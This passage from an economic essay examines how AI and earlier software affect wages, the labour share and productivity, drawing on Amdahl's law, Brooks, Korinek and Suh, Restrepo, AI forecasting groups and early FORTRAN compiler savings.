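Average pay can rise even when labour's share of output falls. If the labour share falls from 60 to 57 per cent while output per hour rises by 10 per cent, average hourly pay rises by 4.5 per cent. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, argue that this is what normally happens. They point out that when labour does nearly everything, moving some tasks to capital raises output by more than it reduces labour's share, and that past a certain point the opposite is true. They estimated, using data on the United States and 11 other industrialised countries, that none had reached that point. They also calculated that the falling labour share contributed about 16 per cent of the growth in American real wages between 1954 and 2019.

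This estimate is fragile because Autor and Kausik's formula uses the logarithm of capital per hour of work in dollars or euros, so counting the same capital in thousands of dollars would give a different answer. Their conclusion also requires competitive markets. They accept that if the labour share falls because firms exercise market power, wages should fall too. That matters for Korea, where about half of the effect that Aum and Shin attribute to software came through higher markups.

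*Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in a different way. In its model, more AI capital lowers the labour share if the elasticity of substitution between AI and labour is above one, but it lowers wages only if the elasticity is above about 3. Aum and Shin's estimate for ordinary software, 1.6, is between the two. If AI's elasticity were similar, average pay would rise while workers' share of income fell. Some workers could still lose a lot, and because relatively few people own most of the capital, a falling labour share tends to make incomes more unequal even when wages rise.

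The evidence on jobs is also mixed. The American firms that Bessen and Righi studied hired more people after investing in custom software, even as labour's share of their revenue fell. In *Implications of Artificial Intelligence and Robots for Employment and Labor Productivity*, Park and Shin (2025) found that employment and productivity rose at Korean firms that adopted AI, while the labour share again fell. However, the immediate increase was in temporary jobs, and some of the growth may have come at the expense of competitors.

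Regional figures, which include those competitors, are less encouraging. Minniti, Prettner and Venturini, in *Unslicing the pie*, studied European regions from 2000 onwards and found that each doubling of AI innovation in a region reduced its labour share by 0.7 to 1.6 per cent. Pay and employment got worse for highly skilled workers. Aum and Shin (2025), in *The Labor Market Impact of Digital Technologies*, compared Korean regions between 2017 and 2019 by how heavily their industries were adopting AI and other digital tools. Total employment in the more exposed regions fell relative to the rest.

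Aum and Shin's February 2025 working paper found that workers with some college education lost jobs while less-educated workers gained them. In the version published in April, which covered cloud computing instead of internet-connected devices, the effect of AI no longer differed by education, and the other technologies did more harm to workers with less schooling. Because the result changed so much between versions, it is weak evidence that digital technology now harms skilled workers most. In both versions, professionals and technicians in IT services lost jobs while vacancies for the same occupations increased, which Aum and Shin take as a sign that employers wanted people with newer skills.

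## The case that the work left to people limits the gains

Supporters of the expansion and replacement views both assume a large saving of labour but disagree about who benefits. Supporters of the slow-gains view doubt that the saving is so large or comes so quickly.

### The speed-up formula

Suppose a job takes one hour, and a tool makes a share *s* of the work go *k* times as fast.

1. The rest of the job still takes 1 − *s* hours.
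2. The part that the tool speeds up now takes *s*/*k* hours.
3. The whole job takes (1 − *s*) + *s*/*k* hours, so it goes 1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*) times as fast as before.
4. As *k* grows, *s*/*k* shrinks towards zero, and the speed-up approaches 1 / (1 − *s*) but never exceeds it.

With *s* at 0.7 and *k* at 10, the job takes 0.37 hours and the speed-up is 2.7. No value of *k* gives a speed-up of more than 3.3. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, after a 1967 paper on computers that divide a calculation among many processors. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies it to AI agents, which can divide up the routine parts of a project but not the parts that need new human thinking.

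| Share of the job speeded up | *k* = 2 | *k* = 10 | *k* = 100 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.11 | 1.22 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 50% | 1.33 | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 70% | 1.54 | 2.70 | 3.26 | 3.33 |
| 90% | 1.82 | 5.26 | 9.17 | 10 |

The budget analyst with the spreadsheet is in the 50 per cent row. Once a tool is fast, extending it to more of the job helps far more than making it faster. In the 70 per cent row, replacing a tool that is 10 times as fast with one that is 100 times as fast raises the speed-up from 2.7 to 3.3, while extending the slower tool to 90 per cent of the job raises it from 2.7 to 5.3.

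*Academia x Industry* (2026) applies the formula to a 2019 study of 5,928 developers at Microsoft, who spent about 44 per cent of their time on work that AI can now help with, such as coding, fixing bugs, testing and documentation. Making that work ten times as fast would make the whole job only 1.66 times as fast.

The formula assumes that the stages of a job follow one another and that nothing else changes. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), a paper on chip design, points out that a team can finish sooner than the formula predicts by checking early parts of a design while later parts are still in progress. This shortens the project without reducing the total work, so it helps with deadlines more than with labour productivity. The gain can also be smaller than the formula predicts. In the model in *Queue & AI* (2026), AI makes drafts easy to produce, but reviewers miss some of the errors,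 and the faulty work comes back to be redone. If the tool in the 70 per cent example also added 13 hours of checking and rework to what used to be a 100-hour job, the speed-up would fall from 2.7 to 2.

### Brooks on deciding what to build

In *No Silver Bullet* (1986), the computer scientist Frederick Brooks argued that programmers were already close to such a ceiling. He divided the difficulty of programming into an *essential* part, deciding exactly what a program must do, and an *accidental* (meaning incidental) part, expressing those decisions in a form that a computer can run. For a payroll program, working out what should happen when someone changes jobs in the middle of a month is essential, while writing the rule in machine code and fitting it into a small memory is accidental.

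Brooks predicted that no single development would bring a tenfold improvement in productivity, reliability or simplicity within a decade. By the formula, a tool that removes only accidental work cannot bring a tenfold gain in productivity unless that work takes up at least nine-tenths of the effort, and Brooks thought earlier tools had already removed too much of it. Most observers credited high-level programming languages with at least a fivefold gain. If a program once took 100 hours, 90 of them spent on accidental work, and such a language cut the total to 20, then 10 of the remaining hours would be essential. Even a perfect tool for the other 10 could only double productivity.

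Brooks thought the essential part would stay hard for several reasons. Large programs have few repeated parts, so their complexity grows faster than their size. They have to fit the arbitrary rules of many institutions and other computer systems, and their users keep asking for changes. No diagram can show a whole program the way a floor plan shows a building.

Brooks also considered the AI of the time. Expert systems, which apply rules collected from human specialists, could pass good practice on to beginners, but someone first had to find a specialist able to state the rules. Programs that wrote other programs from a description of the problem worked for a few well-understood tasks, such as sorting, and Brooks found it hard to imagine how anyone could extend this to ordinary software. That judgement was wrong, since AI coding agents now do it routinely. The larger argument doesn't depend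 on it, because someone still has to decide what to ask the agent for, and Brooks thought that clients usually don't know what they want until they have tried a version of it.

The argument's weak point is the size of the essential share. Brooks believed conceptual work took up most of a programmer's time but gave no measurements.

Brooks also pointed out that a firm can avoid the limit by buying a program instead of writing one. In 1960, the buyer of a $2 million computer could afford another $250,000 for a custom payroll program. A firm with a $50,000 machine in the 1980s could not, so it bought a standard package and changed its payroll procedures to fit. This spared it nearly all the work of creating the program, including most of the decisions. Brooks calculated that when *n* users share a program, its developers are in effect *n* times as productive. The limit therefore applies to writing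 a given program, and the cost of getting a payroll done can fall much further. This is consistent with his prediction, since he saw the mass market for software as a long-run trend and expected many improvements together to bring a tenfold gain.

### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make a similar argument about the whole economy. *AI as Normal Technology*, their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity and the internet and predicts that its transformative effects will take decades. Researchers first have to invent a method, then companies have to turn it into products, users have to learn what the products are good for, and finally organisations and laws have to adapt. Narayanan told the technology publisher O'Reilly that the last stage takes longest, and gave the example of factories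 that gained little when they first tried electricity.

The prediction doesn't require AI progress to slow down. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor explain that many of the limits lie outside the AI systems, so better systems can't remove them. Air traffic control, for example, still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks of not modernising it are obvious. They add that neither a disappointing new model nor a breakthrough should change how convincing anyone finds their view. This is consistent with their argument, but it means tests of what AI can do provide little evidence about whether they are right. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for the World Bank, Narayanan suggests a different measure for each stage: benchmarks for methods, experiments with users for products, surveys for early adoption, and economic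 statistics for the final adaptation.

They have kept this position as AI has improved. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but still think that human and organisational change will set the pace of its effects. In medicine, for example, AI may greatly speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and the risks to patients. If discovery took four years and trials took eight, instant discovery would shorten the process by only a third. The length of trials depends partly on policy, and Kapoor and colleagues want researchers to ask whether regulators could work differently and whether computer simulations could replace some of the testing.

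### Why software engineers still have jobs

Software engineering is a hard test of the slow-gains view, because AI is especially capable there and few regulations delay its use. In *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) divide the job into deciding what to build, executing the plan, and delivering a product that somebody has checked and will answer for. They think AI has already compressed most of the execution and left the other two parts largely unchanged.

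A review of studies found that coding took between 9 and 61 per cent of developers' time. If AI made coding instant and changed nothing else, developers would work 1.1 times as fast at the low end and 2.6 times as fast at the high end. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) found that AI increased the amount of code much more than the number of software releases.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people will still decide what to build, because that requires knowledge of users, markets, regulations and the organisation's priorities, and that people will still deliver it, because someone has to understand the system well enough to be accountable for it. They expect the engineer to become something like a crane operator, who supervises a machine that does the heavy lifting.

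One objection is that AI will learn to make the decisions too. People who make this case accept that AI will make more of them. But a decision that any firm can hand to AI gives no firm an advantage over its competitors, so they expect people to move on to higher-level decisions, and to keep doing so as software gets more complex. This is a good reason to think that human judgement will stay valuable, but it doesn't show how many people will need to exercise it. If AI made nine-tenths of the decisions, one engineer might be able to look after ten projects, and the number of jobs would again depend on how many projects customers wanted.

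Narayanan and Kapoor argue for human delivery partly because current AI is unreliable, a problem better AI could fix. If that happens, they say, societies can still choose to keep people accountable through laws and professional norms. That choice seems likely for hospital software and less likely for a small firm whose customers will accept some risk to save money. They also call the lack of data on poorly supervised AI in high-stakes work a critical gap. Their evidence therefore doesn't fully support their claim that better AI alone can't remove the outer parts of the job.

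### How the share changes

All these ceilings assume a fixed *s*, but tools keep extending to new tasks. In the 70 per cent example, the first tool cuts a 100-hour job to 37 hours, 30 of them unassisted. If a second tool speeds up 20 hours of that unassisted work tenfold, the job takes 19 hours, a total speed-up of 5.3, compared with the old ceiling of 3.3.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, examined how much machines taking over new tasks has mattered for productivity. In their model, output requires many tasks that can't easily replace one another, so the slowest tasks hold back the rest. They estimated that 87 per cent of the growth in the total factor productivity of American private business between 1950 and 2023 would have disappeared if machines had taken over no new tasks after 1950, even with machines and workers improving at their actual rates. Productivity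 would have risen by roughly 12 per cent instead of more than doubling.

This result supports the idea of a ceiling, because better machines for the same tasks would have achieved little. It also counts against any long-range forecast that holds *s* constant. The estimate is rough, because Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's research tool to date the automation of each task. They call this a "heroic measurement" and warn that the numbers may change. The estimate also covers all machinery, including tractors and looms, not just software.

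Their model assumes that the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.3. As evidence that it is below one, they note that the share of American business income paid to information technology peaked at about 4.3 per cent around 2000 and has since fallen to 3.0 per cent, despite an enormous increase in computing power. An elasticity below one seems to conflict with Aum and Shin's elasticity of 1.6 for software in Korea. The two may differ partly because 0.3 applies to a fixed division of tasks between people and machines, whereas a Korean factory facing high wages can also give software new tasks.

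When Jones and Tonetti assumed in the model that AI would continue the broad historical pattern, economic growth reached only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075. When they assumed that the whole economy would automate as fast as the computer industry has, growth exploded, but not until around 2060. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) illustrates the delay with the desktop computer, which has 100 million times as many transistors as it had in the 1970s but still needs a person to choose which calculation to run.

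People also reorganise their work around a tool. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) models a product whose value depends on multiplying together the quality of each task, and workers who spend the time they save on their remaining tasks. Suppose a job has three equal tasks and a machine takes over one of them at the same quality. The worker can then spend 50 per cent longer on each of the other two. If quality rises in proportion to time, the product is worth 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 times as much, whereas the speed-up formula gives a gain of at most 1.5 times. In practice, quality probably rises less than proportionally.

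Reorganisation can make the gains arrive in jumps. *Workflows and Automation* describes workers who keep doing tasks that a machine could do, because the practice makes them better at related tasks that the machine can't do. Automating a group of such tasks changes little at first, then a lot once the last few are automated. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, also predict uneven gains as AI becomes able to do several steps in a row without handing the work back to a person. If these models are right, a period of small gains is weak evidence that later gains will also be small.

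### Signs that the remaining work is shrinking

Surveys of how people divide their time can mislead. In the 70 per cent example, the unassisted work takes 30 hours both before and after the first tool arrives, but its share of the job rises from 30 per cent to 81 per cent. If a survey showed that engineers now spend most of their week on planning and review, the time those tasks take on each job could still be growing, shrinking or staying the same.

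The hours people spend specifying, checking and correcting each finished project would be better evidence. If those hours fell at many firms, with projects of similar difficulty and no increase in failures, the work left to people would be shrinking. Gains in finished projects per worker should then start to catch up with gains in the speed of individual tasks.

Tests of open-ended work could give an earlier sign. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between how AI performs on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones. In their first trials, expert reviewers rejected research papers produced by AI agents, and they plan to repeat the trials with newer models. If the newer models produce acceptable papers, that would show that AI can do some of the deciding as well as the executing, although employers might still be slow to rely on it.

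In Jones and Tonetti's model, the share of the economy's income paid to computing falls when computers get better at the tasks they already do and rises when they take over new ones. A lasting rise would suggest that AI was taking over more of the work left to people, though a boom in data centre construction could also raise the share for a few years.

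## The case that past software is a poor guide to AI

Work that programs couldn't do limited what earlier software achieved. Those who see AI as a break from past software think it can do that work too, so the history of compilers and spreadsheets may be a poor guide to what comes next.

Earlier programs could follow only written rules, so they left much of the budget analyst's job unchanged. An AI system learns from examples, so a firm can ask one system to propose the assumptions, do the arithmetic, check the result and draft the explanation. It may do some of these tasks badly, but nobody has to work out the rules of good judgement before a computer can attempt them.

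### From most of a job to all of it

In the speed-up formula, increasing *s*, the share of the job that a tool speeds up, from 0.7 to 0.99 raises the limit on the job's overall speed-up from 3.3 times to 100 times. When *s* reaches 1, there is no limit, and the job goes *k* times as fast.

| Share of the job speeded up | *k* = 10 | *k* = 100 | *k* = 1,000 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
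| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 91 | 100 |
| 100% | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | none |

A tool that works 1,000 times as fast as a person speeds up a job by a factor of 91 if a person still has to do the last 1 per cent, and by a factor of 1,000 if the tool does it all. That last 1 per cent hardly matters if the tool is slow.

Whether a project still needs any human work matters even more for employment. If a project that took 100 hours still needs one hour of a person's time, a hundredfold rise in demand will keep everyone at work, much as demand for cloth once did for the weavers Bessen studied. If it needs no human time, extra demand creates no jobs on those projects. There is very little historical evidence about that case, because automation has rarely eliminated a whole occupation.

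In the past, the reinstatement effect gave displaced workers new tasks to move to. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, doubt that new tasks would offer the same protection against a general-purpose system. They argue that new jobs only recombine old abilities. The new job of writing instructions for AI systems, for example, combines deciding what output one wants, drafting a request, reading the answer and judging whether to try again. A system that can do each of these can probably do the new job as soon as it appears.

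They assume this in their model and don't test it. Combining familiar steps over a long project may itself be hard. But the assumption makes the many job titles that didn't exist in 1940 less reassuring for supporters of the expansion view, because a job can have a new title without requiring any ability that machines lack.

### Wages as machines take over every task

Korinek and Suh built their model to study the approach to *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), which they define as AI that can perform all the tasks people can. They make four main assumptions:

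- Work consists of very small tasks that never change and that differ in how much computing a machine needs to do them.
- Machines can do every task below a certain level of difficulty, and that level rises exponentially.
- The economy needs all the tasks, because one can't easily replace another.
- On any task that machines can do, a unit of capital produces as much as a unit of labour.

As machines become able to do more tasks, firms spread their plentiful capital over more of them, which raises output and wages. But workers also crowd into the remaining tasks, where each extra person adds less output. The table applies Korinek and Suh's formula to an economy with ten units of capital per worker and an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.5. Output and wages both start at 1.

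| Tasks machines can do | Output per worker | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 50% | 3.6 | 3.3 | 91% |
| 70% | 7.2 | 4.7 | 65% |
| 80% | 9.6 | 3.7 | 38% |
| 90% | 11.0 | 1.2 | 11% |
| 100% | 11.0 | 1.0 | 9% |

In the model, wages peak when machines can do about 70 per cent of tasks. By 90 per cent, wages have fallen by nearly three-quarters from their peak, even though people are still needed for the remaining tasks. An economist who watched this economy until machines could do 60 per cent of tasks would have seen wages rise throughout, and might well have predicted that they would keep rising. Two centuries of rising wages could therefore be compatible with a later collapse, though the model doesn't show that one will happen.

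The table holds capital fixed. In practice firms would invest more, which makes labour scarcer relative to capital and raises pay, so wages depend on whether investment keeps up with automation. One possibility is that machines take over a constant percentage of the remaining tasks each year, so that some always remain for people. With the values in Korinek and Suh's simulations, long-run wages then grow at twice the rate of automation, up to a rate of 9 per cent a year. Above that, faster automation slows wage growth, which reaches zero at 18 per cent. At still higher rates, wages fall to what capital earns and stay there. Their *business as usual* scenario assumes a rate of 1 per cent.

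| Scenario | What machines take over | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year, without end | Rise by about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before the 20 years are up |
| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks quickly, the rest slowly | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

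In both AGI scenarios, wages end up about 64 per cent below their starting level, while output grows by 18 per cent a year and nearly all of it goes to the owners of capital. These percentages depend on values that Korinek and Suh chose for illustration. The scenarios' timelines of 5 and 20 years come from a range that the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton gave in 2023.

Changes to the model can make the outcome better or worse for workers. If production also needs a resource in fixed supply, such as minerals, wages peak after about ten years even under business as usual. If machines automate research too, technology can improve so fast that wages rise again. A society could also reserve some jobs for people, such as judge or priest. In the baseline AGI scenario, a government that wanted the fastest wage growth would start holding back automation in year 14. Wages would then keep rising, but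 the country would eventually give up almost all the output it could have had.

### The cost of computing

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) explains why wages wouldn't fall to zero even if a machine could do any job. The paper assumes that AI can do all valuable work given enough computing power, and that computing power is limited at any moment but grows without end. Restrepo joined an economic advisory council at the AI company Anthropic in May 2025.

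Suppose a machine needs $40 of computing to do an hour of an engineer's hardest work. No firm will pay the engineer more than $40 an hour, because the machine would be cheaper. But the engineer is still worth $40 an hour, because hiring one frees that much computing for other uses. Once machines can do all essential work, pay therefore depends on how much computing a worker saves, and it no longer rises as the economy grows.

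Restrepo distinguishes *bottleneck* work, such as producing energy, which has to expand for the economy to keep growing, from *supplementary* work, such as live performance or hospitality, which doesn't. In his account, machines eventually do all the bottleneck work, though people may still work alongside them. Some supplementary work may stay entirely human, but only where people do it for less than the computing would cost.

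Restrepo argues that workers' pay could not rise above the cost of the computing needed to do the same work. People would still specialise in whatever they do relatively best, as countries do in trade, and they would gain from it, but the limit on pay would remain. His reason is that the number of people is fixed while computing power keeps growing. If an essential task depended on people alone, it would hold back everything else, and using computers for it would become more and more worthwhile.

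The labour share falls towards zero as computing power grows. If computers can do as much work as the whole labour force, workers receive at most half of all income, and if they can do ten times as much, at most 9 per cent. This could take a long time. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second and that all the world's computers together perform about 10²¹. Computing power would have to grow between 80,000-fold and 8-million-fold to match 8 billion brains. These figures are a poor guide to timing, though, because a computer can do some tasks, such as arithmetic, with far less computation than a brain uses.

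Restrepo also proves that workers as a group earn at least as much after AGI as they would in an economy with no computing at all. This seems to contradict Korinek and Suh, but it doesn't rule out a large fall from today's pay. In the table above, the wage with full automation equals the wage with none, and both are far below the peak. The proof also assumes that production needs no other scarce resource, such as land.

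The shortage of computing could make the change gentler. If firms know how to automate more work than they have chips for, they start with the most valuable uses, and people keep the other tasks for a time. In Restrepo's model, total wages then rise throughout the transition, although some groups have temporary losses. If computing is plentiful and firms are waiting for better algorithms, each advance can displace people immediately, and a group's pay drops suddenly when machines become able to do the last task that only its members could do.

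Both papers take AGI as their starting point, so they are no evidence that anyone will build it, or when.

### Forecasts for the next few years

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, expects AI to break from the pattern of past software very soon. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in the group's November *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a *superhuman AI researcher* will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They mean AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028.

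Lifland and colleagues' main reason is a study of Anthropic by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI. METR estimated that since October 2025 the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast as before on a combined score from many tests. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. Eighty per cent of a 90 per cent acceleration is roughly 70 per cent, so Lifland and colleagues concluded that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, the chance of this happening by November was below 4 per cent in even their most aggressive model.

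They then extended several trends, including Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI had automated. The simple extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028 for the superhuman researcher. But several of these methods rely on data about the same company, so their agreement is weaker support than it looks. The METR estimate is also uncertain. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests gave an acceleration of 1.1 to 2.9 times. Most of the tests had clear goals and answers that METR could check. METR ruled out faster growth in training computation as the explanation, but its public report omits the specific evidence.

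The group has both overestimated and underestimated the pace of AI progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measured progress had run at about 65 per cent of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75 per cent. By November they were saying they had expected too little progress.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel changed his position in the same month. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) recalls thinking earlier in the year that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. His reasons are evidence that AI is already speeding up AI research, including METR's study, and AI's progress in mathematics. In 2023 models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers,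 and in 2026 a model took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous in the subject.

Patel thinks AI research suits these systems even better than mathematics does. Mathematicians want new concepts and deeper understanding, whereas AI companies mainly want to know whether a change makes a model smarter or cheaper to train, which they can test by experiment. A system that persistently tries a huge number of ideas could therefore achieve a lot without any new theory.

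The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Patel quotes, sees very little evidence that AI can "ask powerful questions" or open up new fields. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability. This is a good answer where the question is already clear, as it often is in AI research, but it is less convincing where the question is still unclear, as it was for Brooks's clients. Patel also rejects the idea that current models could automate all white-collar work, pointing to basic learning abilities they lack (*Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel, 2026).

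### A longer forecast

The step from automated AI research to automated everything is the weakest in these forecasts. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, disputed it in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a discussion with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project. The forecast of a sudden leap depends on better AI continuing to improve AI with roughly fixed amounts of computing power and data, perhaps making ten years of progress in six months. Erdil thinks there is too little evidence for this and puts its chance at 10 to 20 per cent over the next three years, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50 per cent.

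Restrepo's model gives Erdil some support. In the model, growth speeds up but doesn't explode when AI does all the science, because research still depends on the supply of computing power. However, Restrepo assumes that AI algorithms eventually stop becoming more efficient, and Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree about whether they would stop soon enough. In the *International AI Safety Report* (2026), Bengio, Clare and colleagues consider it plausible that progress to 2030 could plateau, continue at its recent rate or accelerate dramatically.

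Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, which is 13 years later than the AI Futures Project's date for automated research but still within the careers of many people working today. Erdil's objection is therefore mostly about timing. If full automation arrived in 2040, the effects of 1980s software could be a reasonable guide to the next few years but a bad one for a student choosing a profession.

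### Looking for an earlier break

Predictions that a new kind of automation was about to arrive were also common in the 2010s. Scholl and Hanson tested them in *Testing the Automation Revolution Hypothesis* (2019), using 1,505 expert reports on how automated 832 types of American job were between 1999 and 2019. They reasoned that a new kind of automation should affect different jobs from the old kind, or raise the overall level of automation.

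They found neither sign. A set of 25 job features explained more than half of the variation in automation, and the best predictors stayed the same throughout. The strongest was whether equipment set the pace of the work, which suggests old-fashioned mechanical automation. Jobs that became more automated did not tend to lose pay or employment. The average level of automation didn't change significantly either, but Hanson concedes in his Overcoming Bias post *Automation* that it may have risen a lot if experts' standards drifted. Someone who called a job "highly automated" in 2019 may have meant a higher level of automation than someone who used the phrase in 1999.

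The Bureau of Labor Statistics reached a similar result by tracking occupations that other writers had said were threatened. It found little support for a general acceleration of job losses or a break with earlier trends, either in employment since 1999 or in its projections to 2029.

Scholl and Hanson's study predates current AI, so although it is good evidence against claims that an automation revolution was under way by 2019, it is no evidence about systems that can write programs or prove theorems. According to a note added in May 2025 to Overcoming Bias' *No Recent Automation Revolution*, five more years of data change the results little. The added data cover the first chatbots but not the agents that can now finish a day's programming on their own.

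Scholl and Hanson went further and suggested that workers have little to fear even if a revolution comes, because past automation wasn't linked to falling pay or employment. This doesn't follow, because that could change along with the technology. In Korinek and Suh's model, automation raises wages for a long time before it lowers them.

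## How far savings from compilers and databases carried through to whole projects

If the work left to people limits the gains from software, a large saving on one task should shrink as more of the surrounding project is counted. Compilers are a good test of this because a few computing centres in the 1950s kept figures for both writing code and the cost of the wider job. Bigger gains were promised for databases and the programming tools that followed, but their effects were not measured as well.

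### What a compiler took over

The IBM team described its compiler in a 1957 paper, and Backus, Beeber and colleagues, in *The FORTRAN Automatic Coding System*, began with school algebra. To find one root of the equation Ax² + Bx + C = 0, an engineer could write a single line:

```
ROOT = (-(B/2.0) + SQRTF((B/2.0)**2 - A*C))/A
```

One asterisk means multiplication, two mean "to the power of", and SQRTF means square root. Without a compiler, a programmer had to break the formula into steps that the machine could execute. In simplified form, they were:

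1. Load B into the register where the machine does arithmetic, divide it by 2, and store the result in a spare memory cell.
2. Load that result, multiply it by itself, and store the square in another cell.
3. Load A, multiply it by C, and store the product.
4. Load the square and subtract the product.
5. Jump to a separate routine that finds the square root, then come back.
6. Subtract the stored half of B.
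7. Divide by A and store the answer.

That makes about 15 instructions, not counting the square-root routine, and the programmer had to remember what each cell contained. The FORTRAN compiler produced all of this from the one line. The compiled code calculated half of B only once, although the formula contains it twice, and squared it with a quick multiplication instead of a slow general routine for powers. Backus put the average at seven machine instructions per FORTRAN statement in *Automatic Programming*, his 1958 account of the system.

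Loops were harder because scientific programs spend much of their time stepping through tables of numbers, and the IBM 704, the computer FORTRAN was written for, had only three index registers to track positions in those tables. The compiler first produced a program for an imaginary machine with as many index registers as the program needed. It then simulated the program to estimate how often each part would run, and used the estimate to fit everything into the three real registers. Backus recalled that the rearranged programs often astonished the people who had written the compiler.

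### Why the output had to be fast

Backus estimated that programming and debugging made up as much as three-quarters of the cost of operating a computer in 1954. He reasoned that programmers at a computing centre usually cost at least as much as the computer, so they accounted for half the total. Debugging took up between a quarter and a half of the computer's time, so it accounted for as much as another quarter of the total. He expected the combined share to rise as computers got cheaper.

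Programmers nevertheless doubted that a compiler could help. Earlier tools of this kind had made coding easier but slowed the computer by a factor of five or ten. Their promoters had also claimed almost human abilities for systems that turned out to be clumsy. Most programmers thought that writing efficient code was creative work that nobody could automate. When Backus and two colleagues described their plans to IBM's customers in 1954 and 1955, most listeners didn't believe the compiled programs would be efficient. They had some reason for caution, since the team kept promising to finish the compiler in about six months but took more than two years.

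The 704 made the problem worse because its circuits did floating-point arithmetic (calculations with numbers of very different sizes) ten times as fast as the subroutines used on older computers. Those subroutines had taken so long that waste elsewhere in a program hardly mattered, but on the 704 any waste would be noticeable.

Suppose a centre spends 100 on a problem: 50 on programmers, 25 on computer time for debugging, and 25 on computer time for the production runs that deliver the results. A compiler then cuts programming and debugging costs to a quarter of what they were.

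| Speed of the compiled program | Programming and debugging | Production runs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No compiler | 75 | 25 | 100 |
| Same as hand-written code | 19 | 25 | 44 |
| Half as fast | 19 | 50 | 69 |
| One-fifth as fast | 19 | 125 | 144 |

If the compiler had slowed programs as much as the earlier tools did, it would have cost more than it saved. Backus feared that users would reject FORTRAN even if its programs ran half as fast as hand-written ones. On these figures, the centre would still have saved nearly a third at that speed, so he may have been too cautious. But a centre that ran the same program every day for months would have spent far more on production runs, and could have lost money by using a compiler that halved their speed.

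Users found that FORTRAN programs ran at about the same speed as hand-written ones. The IBM team had spent 18 person-years on the compiler, much of it on efficiency.

### What the first users saved

The 1957 paper describes one job in detail. After a one-day course and some time with the manual, a programmer wrote a program of 47 statements in four hours. The compiler turned it into about 1,000 instructions in six minutes, and the program worked after the programmer corrected one mistake. The programmer guessed that coding it by hand might have taken three days, plus time for debugging. With eight-hour days, that is a sixfold saving, or twofold if the course counts as part of the job, though the programmer wouldn't need the course again. Backus and colleagues warned that a single case chosen by a system's own designers is seldom a good measure.

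Most computing centres had no accurate figures, but the Service Bureau Corporation, which wrote programs under contract, kept careful records of programmers' time and of the computer time used in debugging. Its average cost per debugged instruction was about a quarter as much with FORTRAN as with assembly language, in which a programmer writes the machine's instructions using short codes. Since a FORTRAN program and an assembly program for the same job had about the same number of instructions, Backus reported a 4-to-1 saving in programming and debugging. The comparison covered many jobs, but none was done in both languages, so the true saving was smaller if programmers chose FORTRAN for the straightforward problems.

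In *Transcript of Discussant's Remarks*, Ryckman, who had supervised computer operations at General Motors' research laboratories, recalled years later that the company's studies found FORTRAN reduced the effort of programming and coding by a factor of 5 to 10 compared with assembly language. But the cost of a typical programming assignment, including people and computer time for programming, compiling and debugging, fell by a factor of only 2.5.

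| What the figure covers | Where | Reduced by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| Effort of programming and coding | General Motors | 5 to 10 |
| Cost of programming and debugging | Service Bureau Corporation | 4 |
| Cost of programming, compiling and debugging | General Motors | 2.5 |
| Cost of solving a problem, including production runs | Calculated from Backus's figures | 1.6 to 2.3 |

The last row combines the 4-to-1 saving with Backus's statement that programming and debugging usually made up half to three-quarters of the cost of solving a problem in assembly language. The two middle rows cover nearly the same costs, so the gap between them probably comes from differences between the two organisations or their jobs. The fall from 5 or 10 to 2.5 within General Motors is therefore the clearest evidence that the saving shrank. It also helps explain Brooks's statement that most observers credited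 high-level languages with at least a fivefold gain, which is about right for coding but too high for the whole assignment.

### How much of the cost was coding

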